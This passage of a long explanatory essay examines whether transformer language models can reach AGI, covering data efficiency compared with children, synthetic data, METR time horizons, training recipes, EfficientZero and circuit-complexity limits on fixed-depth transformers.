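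That estimate now looks too high as a threshold for useful research. An OpenAI model has disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long failed to resolve, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, noted in remarks reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. No known training run has used anywhere near $10^{35}$ operations. But one disproof doesn't show that a model can reliably write papers, and the supply of human text is still finite.

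Synthetic data, meaning training data that models generate, might fill the gap. A model can work out the consequences of what it has read, although it can't observe anything new by writing. It might write a thousand exercises, inferences and worked examples from one paper on a rare subject. The developer would discard those that failed a check and train on the rest. Patel's Believer adds that a model doesn't have to judge reasoning perfectly for this to work, as long as it is better at judging reasoning than at producing it.

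The value of synthetic data depends heavily on how it is checked. A proof checker or a software test can reject a wrong answer that the model rates as correct. If the only judge is another model that tends to make the same mistakes, training may reinforce them. Training models on their own output can also reduce its variety, a problem called model collapse. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, considers this an obstacle to human-like learning in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025. If synthetic data helped only in fields with automatic checkers, it would not replace human data in general.

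The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal records and staff from August to October 2026. It found no major obstacle in data, computing power or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The finding is a reason to doubt that a data shortage is about to halt progress, but outsiders can check little of the evidence behind it.

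In 2023, Patel himself thought scaling would probably fail if synthetic data didn't work. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

### Staying within the training distribution

Byrnes's third deficiency, the breakdown in unfamiliar cases, matters less if such cases are rare. A model trained on much of what people have written, and then on thousands of simulated jobs, may seldom encounter anything very different. If so, it would also seldom need a new concept. Developers can also keep widening the range of situations that training covers. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them.

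This argument is harder to sustain for long tasks. Suppose each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without this happening is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model may recover from a mistake, but a system that handles short questions almost perfectly could still fail at most month-long projects.

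Research is a difficult case because its purpose is to go beyond what people have already written. Karpathy thought agents were not very good at going beyond what internet data covers, and suspected they relied too much on memorised knowledge. For other work, the argument would fail if ordinary jobs kept producing cases that training had missed, or if training in each new environment improved performance only on closely similar tasks. Patel suggested to Sutskever that the better goal might be a method that learns from one environment and improves at others.

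### What METR and Epoch have measured

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ (a different constant from the one above) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can do half of all four-hour jobs.

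METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

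On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the concern that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer.

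The horizon also has a statistical problem, because difficulty for an AI doesn't rise steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Later doublings of the horizon represent more improvement than doublings within that early range.

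A separate objection is that even an accurate horizon may not apply to ordinary work. In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. According to Naam, in OpenAI's internal data the length of real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These data are also an imperfect test, because companies choose which tasks to give their models and which data to release. Still, the gap makes it risky to convert a horizon directly into a forecast about jobs.

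The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch estimates for the period since 2024. These scores show no plateau, but Astra's reported recurrence makes its score uncertain evidence for plain transformers.

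Progress inside Anthropic may be faster. Infobae reported that METR estimated the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on a benchmark index that Anthropic uses. The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

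METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. This supports the expectation that progress will continue, but it is weak evidence that transformers will suffice, because the faster research could include changes to the architecture that Anthropic hasn't published.

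These figures measure what a model can do after training, but they don't directly measure how efficiently it learned. Two models could have the same ten-hour horizon even if one had trained on a hundred times as many examples. Sutskever compared two students who both do well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models were like an extreme version of the first. He also suspected that developers choose training environments with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores without making the models much better at anything else.

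A fair test of efficiency would control for prior knowledge and practice, as Chollet's definition requires. Success on long tasks is some indirect evidence of efficiency. A programmer's day-long task often involves working out how unfamiliar code behaves, and a model that succeeds has probably learned something from its context. But this doesn't address Byrnes's doubt, which was about learning in the weights, because the model's learning from context is in its activations.

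### Keeping the transformer and adding to it

In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, the reader who bet on a system with a crucial GPT-like part compared such a system to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated who was winning, and a tree search used both to look ahead. The reader found the structure around the networks more interesting than the networks, but doubted that it would have worked nearly as well without them. In a general system, a transformer might suggest ideas while other components search through them, test them and store the good ones.

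The analogy is limited because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could look ahead with a perfect simulator. Nobody has one for running a company. A larger network can also do some of the work of the components around it, as Gwern argued about AlphaZero, so an addition that seems essential at one scale may only improve efficiency at another.

Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggested in 2020 that a model could write commands for a computer and hand over the calculations it does badly. Coding agents now do this routinely, so tool use no longer separates the view that transformers will suffice alone from the view that they need additions. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model also needs a different way to compute, remember or learn. One commenter thought attention had already supplied an important missing operation, because it multiplies one function of the input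 by another and so lets a network memorise things quickly within a pass. He or she didn't know how many more such operations AGI would need, but saw few obvious candidates in the brain.

Karpathy's position is close to the AlphaGo analogy. He compared the transformer to a piece of cortical tissue because it can learn patterns in text, audio or video, but he thought much of the rest of human intelligence was still missing. In October 2025 he said that agents could not yet replace an employee because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't use computers well and lacked continual learning. He guessed that fixing these problems would take about a decade, basing the estimate on intuition and some 15 years in the field.

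Karpathy wants to keep the language model because of an earlier failure at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned little, because random clicking almost never earned a reward and the network had no useful knowledge to start from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model. Karpathy would also like to remove much of the model's memorised knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

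Some items on his list concern the products of 2025 more than the architecture. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, agreed at the time that agents that could learn continually and replace people were not coming soon, but noted that coding agents that run tools in a loop already worked well. Of the items on the list, continual learning bears most directly on Byrnes's argument.

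Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, and they still learn both well. He inferred that people have a better general method of learning.

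He said he had ideas about this method but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders have nothing to test. He also said neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to reproduce. He didn't blame the transformer, and the missing principle could be a new way to train the same network, in which case the architecture would not be the barrier. He wants to build a system like an eager, very intelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. By his account, even a person isn't an AGI if the term means something that can do everything from the start.

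Altman seems to have expected a new architecture to bring a large further gain over transformers, but not necessarily to be a condition for AGI. In March 2026 Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, quoted him as betting that researchers would find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling won't be enough. But the remark appears to come from a talk at Stanford that February, where Altman also told students that a current sophomore would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

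The Decoder reported that Altman, at another Stanford event, called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided" but conceded that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. His company profits from confidence in scaling, so his concession is probably more informative than his prediction. A new architecture might not solve the data problem either. Patel's Skeptic argued that closing a 100,000-fold gap would take a much bigger jump in sample efficiency than the one from LSTMs to transformers.

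The addition view is easy to defend while nobody says what the addition is. A useful test would name one, then compare transformers with and without it on the same data and computing budget. The latent-feedback experiment by Xiong and colleagues is a comparison of this kind, though it doesn't settle what would happen at much larger scale or on long problems. The three views make different predictions on five points:

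| Point | Barrier view | Sufficiency view | Addition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The architecture has the wrong inductive bias, so it will keep needing too much data | Developers pay for the data once, and synthetic data fills the gaps | Pretraining is a good start, but later learning needs a more efficient method |
| Depth | A fixed number of layers limits deliberation, and written notes are a poor substitute | Written reasoning provides enough extra steps | Recurrence or search provides the extra steps |
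| Approximation | Imitated reasoning fails in unfamiliar cases | Broad training makes such cases rare or teaches the real algorithm | Search, simulators and checkers catch the failures |
| Continual learning | More training of the present kind will not turn experience into usable concepts | Long contexts and occasional retraining are enough | The system needs lasting memory or a better way to update its weights |
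| New concepts | The model stays close to concepts that people already use | Existing concepts cover most work, and further training can extend them | Other components help the model test new concepts and keep them |

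## How much data transformers need compared with people

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that a child hears $10^7$ to $10^8$ words in early development, while many current language models train on $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$. By these estimates, a model reads between ten thousand and a million words for every word a small child hears. This ratio is the simplest evidence for Byrnes's claim that transformers learn inefficiently.

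The ratio of a model's training data to a child's language input depends on the child's age. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Training on $10^{13}$ words still gives a model at least ten thousand times as much input as the 13-year-old.

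### Is the comparison fair?

Children learn from more than words. They also see what people are talking about, handle it and watch what happens. Sight can't be essential, because blind children also learn to speak, as Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. But blind children still have touch, movement and people who answer them.

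Mayer Martins and colleagues tested a rough substitute for those answers. They pretrained a model with the design of GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, and had it write 331,200 short stories. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning used these scores to adjust the model's weights. After one million words of this interaction, a model that had read 90 million words scored higher than one that had read 500 million words and had no feedback.

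The reduction in training data applies only to storytelling, as judged by one model. Scores on most of the other language tests barely changed, and the reward included a bonus for length. The million words can't include the stories the model itself wrote, and the teacher model had learned from far more text than any parent has. Feedback may well explain part of the gap between transformers and people, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

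Evolution also gave the child a head start. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte at two bits each, and only part of that concerns the brain. A corpus of $10^{13}$ words takes up tens of terabytes. Genes therefore can't hold nearly as much information as a training corpus, but they could specify a much better way of learning from experience. That would explain why children need less data than transformers, but it wouldn't remove the difference, since Byrnes thinks transformers lack such a way of learning.

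A frontier model learns much more than a child. Its training text covers tax law, organic chemistry, dozens of human languages and most programming languages, and nobody could learn all that from 50 million words. A fairer comparison trains a model on as many words as a child gets and tests it only on what a child learns from them.

### Grammar from 10 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. In the 2025 round, the winner on language tasks at 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, chosen according to what it already predicted well. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-token prediction, according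 to Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*. These entrants got more from the same words largely by changing what the network had to predict.

Yang and colleagues tested a harder kind of grammar. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition argue that children master some rules despite hearing almost no direct evidence for them, so they must be born with knowledge of language. For example, English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", though parents don't explain why. The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers on a mixture of mostly transcribed speech, children's stories and simple prose. They checked whether the models gave the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

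| Rule | Age at which children show it | 10 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands (which phrases a question word can come from) | 3–6 | 68.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Forming yes/no questions | 3–5 | 55.7% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding (whom "herself" refers to) | 3–6 | 52.8% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 3 | 77.7% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

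The researchers removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules from the training text for the models in the 10-million-word column. All four scores were still above chance, so a child's amount of text contains indirect evidence that a transformer can use. This counts against the strongest claims about innate grammar and against the idea that transformers learn nothing abstract without billions of words.

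The models learned less efficiently than children. After training on ten times as much text, they still scored at chance on yes/no questions, whereas children start to get these right between the ages of three and five, after hearing perhaps 6 to 60 million words. The full GPT-2 did badly on "wanna", probably because written text rarely contains the word. The child studies used different methods, so the percentages can't be converted directly into ages.

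### Models trained on recordings from children's homes

Feng, Tan and Frank trained models on transcripts from BabyView, a collection of video recorded from the child's viewpoint. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families and totalled about 2.8 million tokens. A small GPT-2 trained on all the families' data picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, while models trained on a single family averaged 55%. Both kinds of model scored at chance (50%) on a test of basic world knowledge.

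Grammar therefore began to emerge from very little speech, but knowledge of the world did not. The second result is hard to attribute to the architecture, because the transcripts leave out everything the child saw and, at Frank's rates, the whole collection represents between three months and two and a half years of listening.

What a language model learns from very little data can be shallow, and a good prediction score may mostly reflect a familiar vocabulary. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Each model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from the model's training sample. A 5-gram model, which counts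 short runs of words, reproduced most of the pattern across homes ($r = 0.91$).

### Children speed up and models don't

Frank's comparison gets closer to the difference that Byrnes had in mind, because it asks whether earlier learning makes later learning easier. It uses parents' repeated reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In the model that Frank fitted, the odds that a child of age $t$ produces a word of difficulty $\delta$ are

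$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\theta(t)-\delta}, \qquad \theta(t) = \xi + \kappa \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H$$

Here $\xi$ is the child's baseline efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The exponent $\kappa$ matters most, because the odds grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If every hour of listening counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1, and the odds that a child knows a given word would be multiplied by 1.1 between 20 and 22 months. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest multiplies the odds by about 2.7 over those two months. A child who heard "book" thousands of times before saying it as a toddler may pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo as a preschooler.

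Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and tracked how quickly each word became predictable. The equivalent exponent stayed close to 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on increasingly large samples. Equal proportional increases in data removed about equal shares of the remaining error.

Some of the acceleration may have little to do with learning from language, because children's brains mature during these years and parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words. Frank also suggests that children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. The experiment doesn't separate these causes or show whether learning would accelerate in a much larger transformer, or in one trained specifically to learn new words quickly.

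### How many times must a model see a fact?

A person may remember a surprising fact after hearing it once. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much transformers can store by training them on biographies of invented people, with each piece of knowledge presented 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Recording which of 300 universities a person attended takes $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits, so at 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold about 240 million such facts.

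The researchers chose 1,000 exposures to measure how much a well-trained model could hold, so the figure is not the number a model needs to learn a fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. A model also needs more training as it fills up. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes small models memorising facts about companies, sometimes over 1,000 or more passes. When there were too many facts for a model to hold, it still could not recall 95% of them after 3,000 passes.

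The number also depends on how well a fact fits with the others. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports an early experiment with BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. BERT recalled about 80% of isolated facts that occurred 100 times in its training text and almost none that occurred fewer than 15 times. But when a fact followed a pattern that other facts shared, one copy was enough. BERT recalled about 80% of exceptions to the pattern after one copy and 100% after ten. This resembles Byrnes's physics student, who learns a new concept quickly because it has to agree with so much else, although a shared pattern is a much simpler kind of support.

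*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence on frequency in a full language model. It followed the open model OLMo through training and found that the model's chance of recalling a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared, so going from 100 mentions to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10 to 100. Limited capacity is probably not the main reason large models fail to recall rare facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight on synthetic sequences, and even at Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure, a model of GPT-3's size could store tens of billions of facts like the university example.

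These experiments suggest that ordinary pretraining needs tens or hundreds of mentions to store an arbitrary fact reliably, and far fewer for a fact that follows from a pattern the model has already learned. None of them gives a single number for the systems of 2026.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers have mostly tried to save computation, because until recently they could always collect more text. Standard training may therefore waste data that a different procedure could use, even with the same architecture. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens without limiting computation.

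The usual methods soon stopped helping, because repeating the text too many times or making the model too large caused overfitting, where the model fits the training text ever more closely but gets worse on new text. The researchers fixed much of this by making weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, about 30 times stronger than normal. They then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

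To measure the benefit, they estimated how much data the standard method would need to match each result. A single model with 1.4 billion weights did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times the data. Averaging five such models raised the figure to 3.75. The paper's headline number, 5.17, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. Users might not have to run every model, since a single small model trained partly on the output of an eight-model group kept 83% of the group's advantage.

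Averaging many models crudely approximates the Bayesian calculation in the stronger argument for generative models, where a learner weighs every explanation that fits the data. Averaging reduces the amount of data needed, which supports the idea that efficient learners approximate Bayesian reasoning. But the averaged models were ordinary transformers, so some of their inefficiency came from the way they had been trained.

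In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved a series of models from the same few training runs instead of training each from scratch, and had each model learn partly from the one before. They then learned how much weight to give each model's predictions. With 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total, they reported a 12.9-fold data saving over the baseline in a public data-efficiency contest. Their own strong version of ordinary averaging had already reached about 10-fold, so the new method added roughly 30%. Kim and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two papers' figures can't be multiplied or ranked.

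Extra computation can replace text only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new data, with quickly diminishing gains after that. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that a fixed body of text limits both the useful size of a model and the useful number of passes, although strong weight decay and averaging can move the limit. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared repetition with paraphrasing in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* and found diminishing returns from both.

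Better training also doesn't seem to produce the acceleration that Frank found in children. Kim and colleagues fitted the error as a function of the amount of data, and the exponent was 0.23 to 0.24 for all three of their methods. The improved methods have lower error for the same amount of data, but at that rate, halving the avoidable error still takes about 19 times as much text with any of the three.

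### Is it the architecture?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the architecture explains the gap with people by training recurrent LSTMs on the same data as the transformers. The LSTMs averaged 60.8% on the four grammatical rules at 10 million words and 71.5% at 100 million, slightly worse than the transformers' 63.6% and 74.7%. This older kind of recurrence therefore doesn't close the gap.

They also tried giving the transformer a better inductive bias. One version was first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets, another used sentence diagrams, and a third started with a bias towards nearby words that faded over time, to imitate a child's limited memory. These changes improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. The biases were human guesses, so their failure doesn't rule out a better one.

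Gülbahar and colleagues tested looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly so they can do more computation without adding many weights. On a 10-million-word sample, the looped model averaged 46.2% across three language tests, against 45.1% for the best standard model. The improvement was small, and more than 16 loops made the results slightly worse. Xiong and colleagues' latent feedback also gave only a modest gain.

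Changing the prediction task has sometimes had a larger effect. Diffusion language models learn to restore text with many tokens hidden, in any order. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these models overtake next-token models when data is scarce and the developer has enough compute to train on it many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports the same crossover. Ni and colleagues say that adding noise to a next-token model helps but doesn't close the gap, but *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens and finds that a well-regularised next-token model can do as well or better. Both kinds of model usually use a transformer, so the disagreement is about training methods.

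So far, better training recipes have saved more data than changes to the architecture. In the experiments with heavy computation, they cut the data needed by a factor of roughly 4 to 13. If a tenfold saving carried over from prediction error on web text to the things children learn, it would reduce a ten-thousandfold gap to a thousandfold one. The architecture could still account for the remaining gap, but these studies didn't test the kind of system Byrnes described, which searches over combinable generative models, so they don't show whether it would learn faster.

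### EfficientZero

The best-known case of a learned model reducing the experience needed for learning comes from video games. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games from about 200 million frames each, or more than a month of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which came close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data. After about two hours of play per game, its mean score across 26 games was 194% of a human tester's, and its median was 109%.

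EfficientZero converts the screen into an internal state and learns to predict how each action would change that state, what reward would follow and how well the game is likely to go. Before each move in the real game, it searches through many sequences of simulated moves, which is close to what Byrnes wanted from a generative model.

Planning alone can't explain EfficientZero's performance, because its predecessor, MuZero, also planned with a learned model and did far worse with the same amount of play. EfficientZero's most important addition was a training signal that made the predicted next state match the state computed from the actual next screen. The network could therefore learn from every frame, even when the score didn't change.

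EfficientZero used convolutional networks, so its success doesn't show that transformers are worse at learning from little data. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli et al., 2022) describes a system that used a transformer as its learned model of the game and slightly exceeded the human average with the same two hours of play. Atari is also a favourable case, with simple rules, frequent rewards and as many restarts as the program needs. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of unfamiliar games, also depend on how many actions a system needs, but a player can't spend two hours practising each game.

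### Where the gap matters in practice

Most of this inefficiency doesn't matter in subjects with plenty of text, such as Python programming. But a disease with a dozen published case reports may never be mentioned often enough for a model to learn its details through ordinary pretraining. Better training methods help with specialised text. Kim and colleagues continued training a small Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. By repeating the text and averaging eight copies of the model, they got better results than the default method did with all 73 billion tokens. But 4 billion tokens is roughly 30,000 books, and the text on the rare disease would not fill one. A doctor can put the case reports in the model's prompt, but this doesn't change the model itself, so the doctor has to supply them again next time.

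Slow or expensive feedback causes a similar problem. EfficientZero's two hours of play amounted to 100,000 actions per game. A laboratory running 20 experiments a day would need almost 14 years to run that many. An accurate simulator could replace most of them, but in much of biology and materials science, people run experiments because they don't know the rules well enough to write such a simulator. The system would have to learn those rules from the few results it had.

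A new field may have only ten papers and some measurements that nobody can explain. Training a model once and running many copies of it doesn't help when there is so little to learn from. People understand the ten papers more easily because they can use ideas from years of learning other subjects. The child-scale models start with no such background, so they are a poor guide to how much a large pretrained transformer could do with the same papers.

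## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Byrnes's second claim was that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can deliberate. Better training can help a transformer learn more from the same text, but it doesn't add layers. Researchers can study the claim with proofs as well as experiments, because it concerns what a network could compute even with the best possible weights.

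### Circuits of constant depth

The proofs compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, which is a network of simple gates that turns a string of bits into a yes or a no. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence even if gates run in parallel wherever possible.

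A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such a family can solve when its depth stays below a single constant for all $n$ and its size grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^3$. Each gate may take any number of inputs. Theorists usually also require a simple procedure that generates the circuit for each length, so that nobody can hide answers in the circuits.

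A constant-depth circuit with MAJORITY gates can decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For a string of 1,000 bits, one MAJORITY gate with some extra constant inputs can check whether there are at least $k$ ones, for each number $k$ up to 1,000. There are exactly $k$ ones if there are at least $k$ but not at least $k+1$, which takes a NOT gate and an AND gate to check. An OR gate then combines the results for all the odd values of $k$. The circuit has about 2,000 gates but a depth of only four, and the depth would still be four for a million bits. The problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve without MAJORITY gates form the class $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which does not include this one.

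$\mathsf{TC}^0$ also contains most of arithmetic. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists addition, multiplication and division of long numbers, and the product of $n$ numbers.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The central theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve a yes-or-no problem in one forward pass, for inputs of all lengths, only if the problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual proof, which replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Attention and the feed-forward part consist of arithmetic, so each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits, such as 96, gives a deeper circuit whose depth is still constant.

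More numerical precision would not help much. Earlier proofs allowed numbers with about $\log n$ bits, and Chiang extended the bound to any polynomial number of bits. He also showed that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and exact numbers could exceed the bound only if its outputs for "yes" and "no" differed by an exponentially small amount, which no hardware could detect.

Less precision makes a transformer weaker. With a constant number of bits per number, it can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Real hardware does use a constant number of bits, often 16. But according to *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), a standard 16-bit format is precise enough to spread attention evenly over about $10^8$ tokens, and another format allows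 about $10^{42}$. So at ordinary lengths, $\log n$ bits is the more realistic assumption.

Li and colleagues object to a different simplification. Most of the proofs add all $n$ numbers exactly and round once at the end, but real hardware rounds after each addition. They proved that the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ bound still holds with this rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the question open for floating-point numbers with $\log n$ bits.

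Even with these assumptions, the theorem alone doesn't show that a transformer fails at anything in particular. For that, a problem has to lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and here the proofs mostly depend on a conjecture. The relevant classes are

$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

$\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with two inputs per gate and a depth that grows like $\log n$. $\mathsf{L}$ contains those that a computer can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory, and $\mathsf{P}$ those it can solve in polynomial time. Researchers have proved that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most of them believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, but nobody has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals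 $\mathsf{P}$. Researchers who claim that transformers cannot solve some problem are usually assuming that two of these classes are different.

Chiang illustrates the presumed boundary with formulas such as $(0 \land \neg 1) \lor (\neg 0 \land 1)$. A transformer can check that a formula's brackets match. Working out whether the formula is true is $\mathsf{NC}^1$-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so a single pass can't do it for formulas of every length if the conjecture holds. By contrast, the limits of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ don't explain a model's mistakes in long multiplication. The model may have too few layers for numbers of that length, or training may not have found the right weights.

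### Shuffling five objects

Tracking a sequence of shuffles is the standard example of a problem that a fixed number of layers presumably cannot solve. Five objects start in the order ABCDE. Each instruction lists the positions from which the new row takes its objects, so 23451 moves the first object to the end and 21345 swaps the first two.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 23451 | BCDEA |
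| 21345 | CBDEA |
| 13245 | CDBEA |
| 54321 | AEBDC |

A model that must answer immediately has to read the four instructions and output AEBDC without writing down the rows in between, but it doesn't have to follow the instructions in order. The first two have the same effect as the single instruction 32451, and the last two have the same effect as 54231. The network can work out both of these at the same time and then combine them. Each round halves the number of instructions, so four instructions take two rounds and 1,024 take ten.

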